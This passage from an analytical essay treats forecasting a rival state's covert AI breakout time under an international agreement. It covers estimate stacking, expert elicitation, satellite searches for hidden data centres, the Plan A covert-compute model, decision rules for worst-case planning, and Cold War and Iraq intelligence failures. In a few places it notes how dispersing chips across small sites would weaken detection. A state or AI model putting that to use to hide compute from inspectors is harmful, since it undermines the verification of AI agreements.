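If the errors in the two inputs are independent, the chance that B would finish in under 19 days is about 1 percent. The planner may believe it is 5 percent, because each of the two values used had a 5 percent chance of being too optimistic. The true 5th percentile is 41 days, more than twice as long as the planner's estimate. The mistake gets worse as inputs are added. With four equally uncertain and independent inputs, each set at its own 5th percentile, the chance of a breakout shorter than the resulting estimate is about one in 2,000.

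This can happen without anyone exaggerating. The analysts who count chips, follow research and study construction may each pass on a cautious figure, and the official who combines the three may not know that each already includes a safety margin. To avoid this, the specialists have to report their full ranges and leave the caution to the official. The same error can also make the combined estimate too reassuring. A government that took the most reassuring plausible value for both chips and methods would put B's breakout time at almost twelve years.

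Stacking is correct only when the errors are perfectly correlated, as the last row of the table shows. Anyone who defends a 19-day estimate as prudent is therefore assuming that if A has underestimated B's chips, it has certainly underestimated B's methods to the same degree.

### Getting ranges from experts

No dataset gives the range for a rival's hidden chips or secret methods, so a government has to ask experts. Structured expert judgement is a set of procedures for doing this with less bias than a meeting. The organiser asks each expert separately for a low, middle and high value, usually the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Separate questions about chips, utilisation and methods work better than one about breakout time, because each expert knows about only some of the inputs. The experts then compare reasons and revise their figures privately, which makes it harder for the most senior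 person to sway the others.

Experts commonly give ranges that are too narrow. Some procedures correct for this by asking test questions whose answers the organiser knows, such as the capacity of a data centre the experts have not studied. When combining the forecasts, the organiser gives less weight to an expert whose 90 percent ranges contain the true answer only half the time.

Agreement between experts is weaker evidence when they have learned from each other. ChinaTalk's median estimate of the computing power smuggled through 2025 was 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's was about 660,000. Each falls well within the other's range. But ChinaTalk's analyst started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and CNAS's method inspired Epoch AI's model of the grey market. If CNAS misjudged the number of vendors, all three estimates may share the error.

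Forecasters can test themselves with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a breakout a 16 percent chance scores 0.03 if it does not happen and 0.71 if it does. Over many questions, forecasters score best by stating the probabilities they believe.

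Breakout is too rare to score this way, so a government has to score its forecasters on related questions whose answers will become known, such as how many diverted chips prosecutors will allege by the end of the year. Even then, the tail of the distribution, which matters most, is hard to check. Suppose events that a forecaster gives a one-in-twenty chance actually happen three times in twenty. Over twenty such forecasts, there is still an 18 percent chance that no more than one of the events will happen, in which case the forecaster will look well calibrated.

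Intelligence agencies usually report to ministers in words. The standard scale for American agencies defines "very unlikely" as a chance of 5 to 20 percent and "unlikely" as 20 to 45 percent. In the example, a breakout within 90 days is "very unlikely" at both 9 and 16 percent, but changing only an assumption about correlation raises the chance to 21 percent, which is "unlikely". The agencies state confidence separately, as low, moderate or high, according to the quality of the evidence and reasoning. A could have low confidence in its 16 percent because it rests on a few intercepted messages. Low confidence here means that one more message might change the estimate a great deal, not that the chance of a breakout is small.

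### When a search finds nothing

Suppose A searches B's territory with satellites and informants and finds no hidden data centre. By Bayes' rule, how much this should reassure A depends on how likely the search was to find such a centre if one existed.

Before the search, A's range implies a 24 percent chance that B has hidden more than 200,000 chips. Suppose the search would find a stock of that size four times out of five, and would never find a smaller one. If the search finds nothing, the chance that B has such a stock falls from 24 percent to 6 percent. The chance of a breakout within 90 days falls from 16 percent to about 7 percent, because most of the fast breakouts in A's distribution depend on a large stock. If the search would find a large stock only one time in five, finding nothing lowers the chance of a fast breakout only to about 14 percent.

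A real search would probably work better for large data centres than for small ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that analysts can estimate the capacity of the largest sites within narrow margins from satellite images, building permits and hardware specifications, partly because the cooling equipment is so big. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or existing databases, and that the many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of AI computing power. These gaps exist even in the United States, where developers publish permits and nobody is trying to deceive a foreign government, so a rival's small sites would probably be harder to find.

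At roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the server and cooling, the 100,000 chips in the example would draw about 140 megawatts. In one building, they would be fairly conspicuous. Spread over five sites, they would draw under 30 megawatts at each, though the slow connections between sites would probably reduce utilisation and lengthen the breakout. A search that finds nothing is therefore good evidence against a single large cluster but poor evidence against several small ones.

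Finding smuggled chips can raise the estimate of how many remain undiscovered. If investigators discover only a quarter of diverted chips, which is Epoch AI's median assumption, each chip they find implies three they have missed. Supermicro and Megaspeed together account for almost nine-tenths of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, and one more case as large as Supermicro's would raise the documented total by half. It is less clear that the estimate of undiscovered smuggling should also rise by half, since a run of successful cases might mean that investigators have become better at detecting smuggling.

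### A published model of a covert project

The AI Futures Project's Plan A contains the most detailed published attempt to put probabilities on covert AI computation. Its supplement, as quoted by a commenter under *Additional research for Plan A*, describes a scenario in which China begins diverting chips a year before a deal takes effect. It estimates with 80 percent confidence that, if China's diversion and America's enforcement are both competent, China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The commenter gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and a reply adds that this is before accounting for detection.

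The top of that range is 14 times the bottom. If the distribution is lognormal, the 90 percent range extends a factor of about 5.4 either side of the median, close to the factor of five in the worked example. *Introducing Plan A* gives only a single figure, 98.5 percent, for the share of chips that the governments could trace. If the hidden 1.5 percent comes from the same model, it lies just above the top of the 80 percent range, so the chance of tracing at least 98.5 percent is about 90 percent, assuming competent American enforcement. A government that doubted its own competence would need a wider range.

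A stock of 1.5 million chips would complete the 10<sup>27</sup>-operation run in the example in less than three weeks, yet Plan A predicts that a covert project would need more than a decade. The times differ because the run is a single task of known size, whereas the project has to do enough research to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and its speed depends on its share of the world's computing power.

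In the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million, half of them used for AI research and development, so the project has about one two-hundredth of the computing power available to legal researchers. In Gan's model, the pace of research varies with the square root of computing power, so the project would advance about one-fourteenth as fast and need about fourteen years to make a year of ordinary progress. This is a rough check rather than the AI Futures Project's own calculation, but it shows how a project with so many chips could still break out so slowly.

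The answer also depends on how many new methods leak to the covert project. The plan's designers expect algorithms to spread and chips not to, so they heavily restrict new algorithms and let legal AI advance mainly by adding chips. *Additional research for Plan A* cites Tom Davidson's objection that the extra chips are "dry tinder", because a state could quickly redirect them to forbidden research if the agreement collapsed. The breakout formula supports this concern, since a state that openly turned ten million declared chips to the 10<sup>27</sup>-operation run would need three days of computation, and nearly all of its breakout time would be setup.

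In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says that many of its team members had different intuitions while writing the covert-project model, that they remain substantially uncertain, and that further work could improve the model considerably. A single combined range hides how much the team members disagreed, which a government might want to know.

### Is the tail only a guess?

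One objection is that the low end of the distribution is guesswork, which the formula makes look like measurement. Nobody has observed a covert AI project. Even Epoch AI, which had indictments and market reports to work from, gives an upper bound for the detection rate of 80 percent in its main text and 60 percent in a footnote. The lower bound is 10 percent in both, but if the true rate were 5 percent, there would be twice as many smuggled chips as at 10 percent.

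The worked example is just as sensitive to the width of the range. If A's range for B's chips is a factor of ten either way instead of five, the 5th percentile falls from 41 days to 23, and if it is a factor of three, the 5th percentile rises to 61. The median is 289 days in all three cases, so evidence about the middle of the distribution cannot show which tail is right. Someone who wants an alarming estimate can get one by widening the range, and this looks like they are just admitting how little they know.

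Yet a government that refuses to use a distribution still has to make the guess. An official who says that B needs "about nine months" has assumed that B has 100,000 chips and uses published methods, without telling the minister what happens if either assumption is wrong. One who says "six weeks" has made a much more pessimistic assumption about B without stating it. With a distribution, colleagues can see the factor of five, ask where it came from and replace it.

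Some results also depend less on the guess than others. Suppose A is unsure whether its chip range should be a factor of three or ten, and gives each an even chance. Decision theorists call doubt about the probabilities themselves ambiguity. The chance of a breakout within 90 days rises only from 16 to 17 percent, while the chance of one within 19 days doubles from 1 to 2 percent. An estimate of whether B could finish before A's inspectors notice and A responds is therefore fairly robust if detection and response take three months, but much less so if they take three weeks.

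The median and the 5th percentile in the example are eight months apart. Choosing which one to plan on is a separate decision that depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

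## Planning against the shortest plausible time

Worst-case planning means choosing policy as if the most dangerous plausible estimate of a rival were true. For breakout time, that is the shortest one. The planner does not have to believe it. A state may think its rival would probably need nine months and still prepare for two, because being caught unprepared would be much worse than preparing too early.

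In arguments over arms control, other cautious decision rules are often called worst-case planning too. These rules can lead to different policies from the same facts.

### Six rules applied to one choice

Suppose B's breakout time is two months, nine months or three years, and A doesn't know which. A can rely on inspectors alone, stay in the agreement but pay for a reserve, or leave the agreement and race. The reserve is a staff and a cluster of chips that could restart advanced training within weeks. The table shows A's loss under each policy, in arbitrary units, after allowing for the chance that B never cheats.

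| A's policy | B needs two months | B needs nine months | B needs three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on inspectors | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Keep a reserve | 50 | 9 | 8 |
| Leave and race | 40 | 35 | 35 |

The reserve has a downside for A even if B is slow. Racing is usually much worse, because A gives up the agreement and takes on the dangers of a race, but racing is the least bad policy if B could finish in two months.

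A worst-case planner looks only at the two-month column. An expected-value planner averages all three columns, weighting each by its probability. A percentile planner acts as if B's breakout time were a chosen percentile of A's distribution, such as the 10th.

Under minimax regret, A compares each policy with the best policy for the same breakout time and picks the one whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. If A relies on inspectors and B needs two months, A's regret is 60, because leaving would have meant a loss of 40 instead of 100. Under the Hurwicz criterion, A takes a weighted average of each policy's worst and best outcomes, putting more weight on the worst the more pessimistic it wants to be.

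Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin expected utility* (1989) gives a rule for a planner who cannot settle on one probability. The planner keeps every probability they consider reasonable, works out a policy's expected loss under each, and judges the policy by the highest of these losses.

Suppose A's best guess is that B has a 5 percent chance of needing only two months to break out, but A would consider any figure from 1 to 15 percent reasonable. A splits the remaining probability evenly between nine months and three years.

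| Rule | Inspectors | Reserve | Leave | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case planning | 100 | 50 | 40 | Leave |
| Expected value | 9.8 | 10.6 | 35.3 | Inspectors |
| 10th percentile (nine months) | 10 | 9 | 35 | Reserve |
| Minimax regret | 60 | 10 | 35 | Reserve |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | 50 | 29 | 37.5 | Reserve |
| Maxmin expected utility | 19.3 | 14.7 | 35.8 | Reserve |

A small change in the decision rule would change some of these choices. B's breakout time is two months at the 3rd percentile, so a planner who used that percentile instead of the 10th would abandon the agreement rather than keep a reserve. Under the Hurwicz criterion, A relies on inspectors if the weight it puts on the worst outcome is below 0.14, and leaves the agreement if the weight is above 0.73.

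Based on the expected losses, the reserve becomes worthwhile when the probability of a two-month breakout reaches about 6.5 percent, but leaving is better than the reserve only above 73 percent. In the worked example with 100,000 hidden chips, B has about a 3 percent chance of finishing within two months if setup takes 30 days, and about 9 percent if it takes no time. Whether A should keep a reserve would therefore depend on the analysts' assumption about setup time, but both probabilities are far below the 73 percent needed to justify a race.

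*Objective and Subjective Rationality* describes a stricter test, under which one option is objectively better than another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the set. A should prefer the reserve to leaving under this test, because the whole range from 1 to 15 percent is far below the break-even point of 73 percent. The test doesn't rank the reserve against relying on inspectors, because the break-even point between those two options, 6.5 percent, falls within the range.

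### Reasons to plan for the worst

The best argument for caution is that one of the two possible mistakes does more harm than the other. If A prepares for a fast breakout that never comes, it wastes money and loses some of the benefits of the agreement. If it prepares for a slow breakout and B moves fast, it may lose the race.

Unequal harm justifies a particular amount of caution, which A can calculate. Suppose A sets its planning estimate at *t* days. If B turns out faster, A loses *L* for each day that it is late, and if B turns out slower, A wastes *W* for each day of unnecessary haste. A's expected loss is lowest when

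chance that B finishes before *t* = *W* ÷ (*W* + *L*)

If being a day late is four times as bad as being a day early, A should plan on the 20th percentile, which is 107 days in the worked example without setup time. If it is 19 times as bad, A should plan on the 5th percentile, or 41 days, and if it is 99 times as bad, on the 1st percentile, or 18 days. Planning on a week makes sense only if being a day late is about a thousand times as bad as being a day early.

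That calculation needs a probability distribution, and some defenders of worst-case planning deny that A has one worth using. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers what regulators should do when they can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. One candidate is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Economists often object that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow it. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes the chooser can assign probabilities, which is the point in dispute.

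Sunstein starts from three conditions under which the philosopher John Rawls thought maximin reasonable. The chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and faces outcomes under the other options that it could hardly accept. A rival's secret AI project may well leave a government without reliable probabilities and facing outcomes it could hardly accept. The second condition holds only if the precaution requires giving up little that the government values. A reserve might qualify, but a government that leaves an agreement gives up a great deal that it cares about. Sunstein similarly objects that eliminating every worst case from AI itself would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth.

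Sunstein also thinks that complete ignorance of probabilities is rare, and that regulators can usually estimate a range for them. If A knew only that the chance of a two-month breakout was between 10 and 30 percent, it could pay for the reserve without narrowing that range, because the whole range lies between 6.5 and 73 percent.

Fear of blame gives officials another reason to assume the worst. An official who misses a breakout will probably face an inquiry, while one who warns of a breakout that never comes can say that the precautions worked. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff, a former CIA analyst and diplomat, writes that American intelligence officers during the Cold War thought underestimating the Soviet threat could bring defeat, whereas overestimating it would only mean buying too much insurance. He observes that nobody directly asked whether policy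 should address the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. That choice belonged to elected leaders and their appointees, but intelligence officers sometimes made it for them by hedging towards the worst case.

Fear of blame explains why officials plan for the worst. It would give the country a reason to want such planning only if the country's losses were as lopsided as the officials', with far more harm from overestimating the rival's breakout time than from underestimating it.

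### What "plausible" leaves open

A worst-case estimate depends on how unlikely a breakout time must be before the planner stops calling it plausible. In the worked example, lowering the cutoff from a one-in-twenty chance to one in a thousand cuts the estimate from 41 days to about a week. Sunstein discusses a defence of maximin by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who limits the rule to realistic outcomes and credible threats. But as Sunstein points out, calling an outcome unrealistic is already a judgment about its probability. Worst-case planning therefore still needs probabilities, even if the planner says only that an outcome is "plausible".

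The estimate also tends to get shorter as analysts think of new routes. Suppose A's analysts think that B would need at least nine months using hidden chips. A colleague suggests that B could rent machines through front companies and finish in six, and another that B could steal a half-trained model and finish in two. Each suggestion can shorten the worst case, but none can lengthen it. A can restore the longer estimate only by showing that a route is closed, which is difficult when the route is hypothetical. The same suggestions would have a limited effect if A used a probability distribution. Giving the theft a 1 percent chance, for example, would raise the chance of a two-month breakout by at most one percentage point.

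Worst-case estimates do not necessarily become more accurate with time. Between 1946 and 1952, American agencies repeatedly estimated what Soviet forces could do in an attack, usually one and a half to two years ahead. Garthoff notes that the projected date moved later as fast as time passed.

Another weakness is that planners often assume the worst about the threat but not about their own response. Suppose leaving the agreement could start a war in which A would lose 200 units. A planner who assumes a two-month breakout and overlooks the risk of war still leaves, because 40 is the smallest loss in that column. A planner who follows maximin compares the worst outcome of every policy, including war, and keeps the reserve, which limits the loss to 50. Considering the worst case for every policy can therefore make A less willing to race.

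*Estimating Intentions in an Age of Terrorism* (2005), which revisits a list of fallacies that Garthoff published in 1978, describes a milder version of the problem. A response built for the worst case may not work against a lesser threat, or may do serious harm.

### The missile gap and the forecasts that followed

We can now compare a long record of Cold War forecasts with what the Soviet Union built. The most famous failure concerned intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. Until March 1957, American agencies expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was nearly right. After the first Soviet ICBM test in August 1957 and the Sputnik satellite launch in October, they moved the date up to 1958 or 1959. They also forecast a rapid build-up, and the supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap.

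Garthoff's figures, compiled from declassified national estimates, show how far the forecasts missed.

| Date of forecast | Soviet ICBMs forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| June 1961, Air Force only | Up to 1,150 by mid-1965 | 209 |
| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
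| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |

According to The American Prospect (1994), satellites showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs, while the United States had 185. Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense that year, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force and the CIA had separate estimates of the missile balance. He had not understood this during the 1960 election campaign, when the missile gap was a prominent issue.

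Garthoff blames the exaggeration on a lack of information and on assumptions that leaned towards the worst case because analysts thought this prudent. The agencies also read the same evidence in opposite ways. During a long pause in Soviet ICBM tests in 1958 and 1959, the Air Force concluded that the missile worked and was being deployed, while the CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly suspected unsolved problems.

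This is serious evidence against worst-case estimating, but the later rows of the table are nearly as strong evidence against the view that governments always exaggerate. From 1963 to 1968 the agencies forecast far too few missiles. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* says the agencies underestimated ICBM launchers in the 1960s by about as much as they had overestimated them in the 1950s. Analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, and did not expect the sacrifices those leaders would make to match or exceed the Americans.

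Worst-case planning would not have prevented that surprise, because it protects a government only against dangers that its analysts have imagined. In 1964 the Air Force, usually the most pessimistic of the agencies, dissented from the forecast for mid-1970 and gave a range of 600 to 900. The Soviet Union had 1,371, so a planner who had prepared for the largest number any agency thought plausible would still have prepared for a third too few.

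### McNamara and Wohlstetter

In the *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, McNamara (1967) defended worst-case planning but also recognized that it could affect a rival. He said that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case" and being able to cope with it, meaning that enough American weapons had to survive any surprise attack to destroy the attacker. He also said that the Soviet Union could not disarm the United States by striking first and was probably not seeking that ability, but that Soviet intentions were in a sense irrelevant because American forces would stay strong enough whatever those intentions were.

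In the same speech, McNamara warned of a nuclear "action-reaction phenomenon". He argued that if the United States built a heavy missile defence across the country, the Soviet Union would add enough offensive missiles to cancel it out (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). He had argued against such defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in June, and the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused. McNamara nevertheless announced a missile defence aimed at China.

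The two parts of the speech are in tension. If each side prepares for the worst plausible version of the other, its preparations make the other's worst case worse. McNamara's rule is safest when a country can meet it with forces that do not threaten the rival's ability to retaliate. A heavy missile defence does threaten that ability.

The American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked this account of the arms race in 1974. He argued that American forecasts of Soviet forces had often been too low, so exaggerated fears explained American policy less well than critics supposed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) built on his work in a study of the action-reaction argument, and says critics routinely use that argument to blame the United States for arms racing.

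The forecasts of 1963 to 1968 support Wohlstetter on missile numbers. A government that expects 700 missiles when 1,371 are coming is hardly overreacting to an inflated threat. His evidence is weaker against McNamara's claim about how the Soviet Union would react, because Soviet leaders could respond to the forces the United States had, whatever Americans forecast. Garthoff reports that the United States added 1,060 missile launchers and bombers between 1963 and 1967, and that the Soviet Union added 1,050 in the next five years. The close match fits a reaction, but the figures do not establish how many the Soviet Union would have built anyway.

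### Team B

The low forecasts of the 1960s helped produce the next alarm. By the mid-1970s some members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the official estimates were complacent, and in 1976 the director of central intelligence, George Bush, let a panel of outside critics examine the same data. *Intelligence Report of Team B* (U.S. Department of State, 1976) says the panel was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious than officially estimated. That is a lower standard than judging a threat likely, so the exercise leaned towards worst-case estimates from the start.

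Garthoff judges that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. The panel forecast a mobile missile defence that never appeared, and described an intense military build-up shortly after Soviet leaders had slowed the growth of their military spending. It even found it ominous that American intelligence had no evidence of a new Soviet way to hunt submarines, though this should have been at least a little reassuring.

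Stephen Rosen of Harvard, replying to Garthoff, conceded some of these errors but defended the exercise. He argued that analysts rarely give up their assumptions voluntarily, and that Team B made them face the possibility that Soviet leaders valued nuclear superiority more than Americans did. That possibility was reasonable to test after the mistakes of the 1960s, when nearly everyone had assumed that the Soviet Union would be satisfied with a modest deterrent. Richard Betts of Columbia University agreed that organised competition between views could be useful, but was troubled that this one ended without the two sides fully confronting each other. An adversarial estimate is most useful as a source of possibilities for other analysts to weigh, and is a poor basis for planning if a government adopts it without that scrutiny.

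Team B had little direct effect on the official forecasts, which soon became too high as well. The main concern was when Soviet missiles would be accurate and numerous enough to destroy the American land-based Minuteman missiles in a surprise attack. In 1973 the agencies expected a high threat by 1982. In 1978, after misreading Soviet missile tests, they brought the date forward to 1980 or 1981, and by the mid-1980s they had pushed it back to the early 1990s. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), some projections in the 1970s were for as many as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. Even in 1990, by Garthoff's count, the Soviet Union had only 10,700 intercontinental warheads of all kinds, including those on submarines and bombers.

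From 1978 to 1985, even the low end of the official range for Soviet warheads was above the number deployed. CIA analysts noticed in 1982 that the forecast for each weapon looked reasonable on its own, but that building all of them would have required an improbable surge in spending. This mistake was similar to the stacking error. By 1986 the analysts could produce a more likely total by running thousands of simulations, but the official estimate did not explain the problem, even in a footnote.

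Over thirty years, forecasts of Soviet forces were too high, then too low, then too high again. A standing rule to add a margin of caution would have improved the forecasts in the 1960s, when they were too low, and made them worse before and after. Garthoff finds that estimates of existing Soviet forces were generally accurate from the early 1960s, once satellites could photograph them, and that the large errors were in forecasts. A breakout time is also a forecast, and it depends partly on methods that satellites cannot photograph.

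### What a defensible rule has to state

When the agencies wrote "up to 500" missiles in 1957, a reader could not tell whether they gave that number one chance in three or one in thirty. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* argues that analysts should assess uncertainty, because trying to eliminate it can make their estimates less accurate, less clear and less useful. For breakout time, that means attaching a percentile to the planning estimate. In the worked example with 30 days of setup, analysts would write "93 days, our 10th percentile" instead of "as little as three months", so a minister would know that they see a one-in-ten chance of a shorter time.

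The rule must also tie the percentile to an action. A might decide to fund its reserve whenever the 10th percentile falls below the time it needs for detection and response. If detection and response together take 90 days, A has three days to spare and can wait, but it would have to act if new evidence about B's chips shortened the estimate by a week. Writing the rule down in advance makes it harder for an official to redefine "plausible" to fit a decision already made. The rule should also list the evidence that would lengthen the estimate, so that A could stand the reserve down again.

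Finally, the rule has to include the losses from being wrong in each direction, because they determine the percentile. In the first table, the reserve leaves A 8 units worse off if B turns out to need three years and 50 units better off if B needs two months. Leaving makes A 35 units worse off in the first case and 60 better off in the second. A small chance of a two-month breakout is therefore enough to justify the reserve. To justify leaving instead, an official has to show that the chance is above 73 percent or that the losses in the table are wrong.

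## Iraq: an underestimate before 1991 and an overestimate in 2002

On Iraq, the agencies that had misjudged Soviet forces made two opposite errors within twelve years, and the first helped to cause the second.

### What the agencies missed

In November 1990, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme. The *Case Study* (2005) by the WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry, describes how surprised the agencies were to learn after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had been far closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected.

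British analysts had separately estimated in September 1990 that without significant outside help Iraq would need at least three years before it could produce fissile material, and another year to make enough for one bomb. Iraq would therefore have enough in late 1994 at the earliest. They assumed that Iraq would enrich uranium only with centrifuges.

Iraq had spent more than $1 billion on at least five enrichment methods, according to the former inspector Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*. The most developed was electromagnetic separation, in which large magnets bend beams of charged uranium atoms so that the lighter U-235 can be collected separately. The United States had used this method to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Iraqi scientists chose it in 1981 partly because the physics was in the open literature and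 the main equipment was not on international export control lists. For the same reasons, foreign governments had little chance of noticing the purchases.

Iraq was slow to disclose its weapons programmes. IAEA inspectors confronted it with evidence of enrichment equipment in the summer of 1991, and the IAEA (1992) published photographs of the large magnet poles they found. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) records that Iraq denied any work on the weapon itself until October 1991. In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had supervised the weapons programmes, defected, and Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages it had hidden.

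The programme was vast but in trouble. By the time of the war, the electromagnetic plants had produced about 1.3 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and virtually no highly enriched uranium. Albright concludes that Iraq could not have made its first 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium before 1992, or before mid-1993 if it started from natural uranium, and would probably have needed at least a year or two longer. The British date of late 1994 was therefore about right, even though the analysts had the wrong technology in mind. The American date was probably several years too late. Both governments were shocked by how much Iraq had hidden, and that impression lasted longer than any comparison of dates.

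Iraq had also tried a much faster route. In mid-August 1990 its leaders ordered engineers to take highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring and build a bomb within six months. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, they intended to divert the fuel after the inspectors' routine visit in November. The project was several months behind schedule when allied bombing stopped it in January 1991. Albright thinks Iraq would have needed until the summer or end of 1991 to finish a device, and significantly longer to fit one on a missile.

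Acton's observation that no violator had tried to seize material under inspection needs qualifying, because Iraq was preparing to do so. British analysts had considered this route in September 1990. They called a bomb by the end of the year conceivable, listed the conditions Iraq would have to meet, and judged the technical difficulties "virtually insurmountable" in the time available. This was a good way to treat a short breakout time, because they explained what it would take without adopting it as their forecast.

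### A clock with no known start

Bombing and inspections destroyed most of Iraq's nuclear programme. Through the mid-1990s, American agencies estimated Iraq's breakout time at five to seven years, measured from the start of a dedicated centrifuge effort to the production of enough fissile material for a bomb. They repeated this estimate in October 1997 but added that they could not tell whether Iraq had already started. If it had restarted in 1991, the five to seven years were nearly over, but if it had not restarted at all, the agencies had no start date from which to forecast.

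Dawn reported that, according to the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency had seen no sign by December 1998, when inspections ended, that Iraq could still physically produce useful amounts of weapon-usable material. In 1999 American analysts still had no specific evidence that Iraq had revived its programme, but noted that it now had a better opportunity to do so. At the end of 2000 they still saw no major steps towards a revival. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) calls the public American assessments fairly reasonable until 2002.

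### The October 2002 estimate

*Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) was a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a statement of the agencies' joint view. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and they gave three timelines.

| Condition | Timeline |
|---|---|
| Iraq obtains enough fissile material abroad | A weapon within several months to a year |
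| Iraq gets suitable centrifuge tubes in 2002 and already has everything else it needs ("much less likely") | Enough material for a weapon by 2005 to 2007 |
| Iraq has to build up its own enrichment | A weapon in 2007 to 2009 |

The last of these dates matches the old five-to-seven-year timeline, counted from 2002. The first depended on a purchase for which the published key judgments gave no probability. A worst-case planner could therefore read the estimate as a warning of a bomb within months, while a planner who wanted the most likely date could conclude that a bomb was at least five years away.

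The agencies' main evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme was its attempt to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium alloy tubes, which they learned about in March 2001. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought they were more likely to be for the bodies of small artillery rockets.

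The Energy Department had the better case. The tubes were made of the same alloy and had exactly the same dimensions as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. They were a poor choice for centrifuges. The department calculated that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of that size to make one bomb a year but was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, far more than any country building its first bomb had operated. The NIE treated a price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the department $19.27 for a tube without the tight specifications.

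The army's experts on conventional weapons made matters worse by advising that the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets, but they did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket. In September 2002 a CIA officer proposed obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency declined, saying it already knew what the tubes were for.

Two agencies dissented in different ways. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) accepted that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to preserve the means. But it saw no compelling case that he had restarted a full programme, and it declined to give a timeline for work it did not see happening. The Energy Department rejected the argument about the tubes but agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. It relied on weaker evidence, including reports of uranium purchases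 in Africa. The main report concerned Niger, and the documents behind it turned out to be forgeries. An Energy Department analyst later told the WMD Commission that the department had not wanted to deny, just before a war, that Iraq was rebuilding.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country, read captured documents and questioned the scientists. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had not tried to revive it. It found no work on weapons design after that year, and thought the tubes were most likely meant for rockets. It also found that Iraq's ability to restart the programme had declined as it lost equipment and scientists. Iraq's real breakout time grew throughout the 1990s, while the agencies' estimate stayed at five to seven years.

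### How the first error led to the second

Analysts had missed a huge programme in 1990, and the National Intelligence Council later observed that in 2002 they feared another surprise like the one in 1991. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis calls this overlearning, in which people who have just been badly wrong guard against the same mistake and become prone to the opposite one. Global Policy Forum quotes the Butler Review, Britain's official inquiry, as concluding that British assessments tended to be coloured by "over-reaction to previous errors", so that worst-case estimates could lose their caveats and become the accepted view.

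Shortly before the 1991 war, British analysts estimated Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile at 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes by assuming that its factories had run at full capacity for two years. They stated this assumption at first, but assessments after May 1991 left it out. Iraq later declared that it had made only 3,859 tonnes over the whole programme and had used most of that against Iran. Inspectors could not fully verify this. But anyone who compared the declaration with the estimate, without knowing about the assumption, would conclude that Iraq was hiding thousands of tonnes.

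Analysts had good reason to consider the surprise of 1991, but they mistakenly applied its lesson to a different situation. In the 1980s, Iraq had fooled inspectors who visited its declared sites. From 1991 to 1998, it faced what Albright calls the most stringent nuclear inspections ever instituted, which made hiding a programme much harder. Analysts should therefore have given more weight to the inspectors' failure to find a revived one.

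The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence identified a second mechanism, which it called layering, in which analysts built new judgments on earlier ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. Suppose an analyst is 80 percent sure that Iraq wants a bomb, 80 percent sure that it has restarted work if it wants one, and 80 percent sure that a certain purchase is part of that work if it has restarted. The chance that all three are true is about 51 percent, but an analyst who treats each step as settled before taking the next will report 80 percent.

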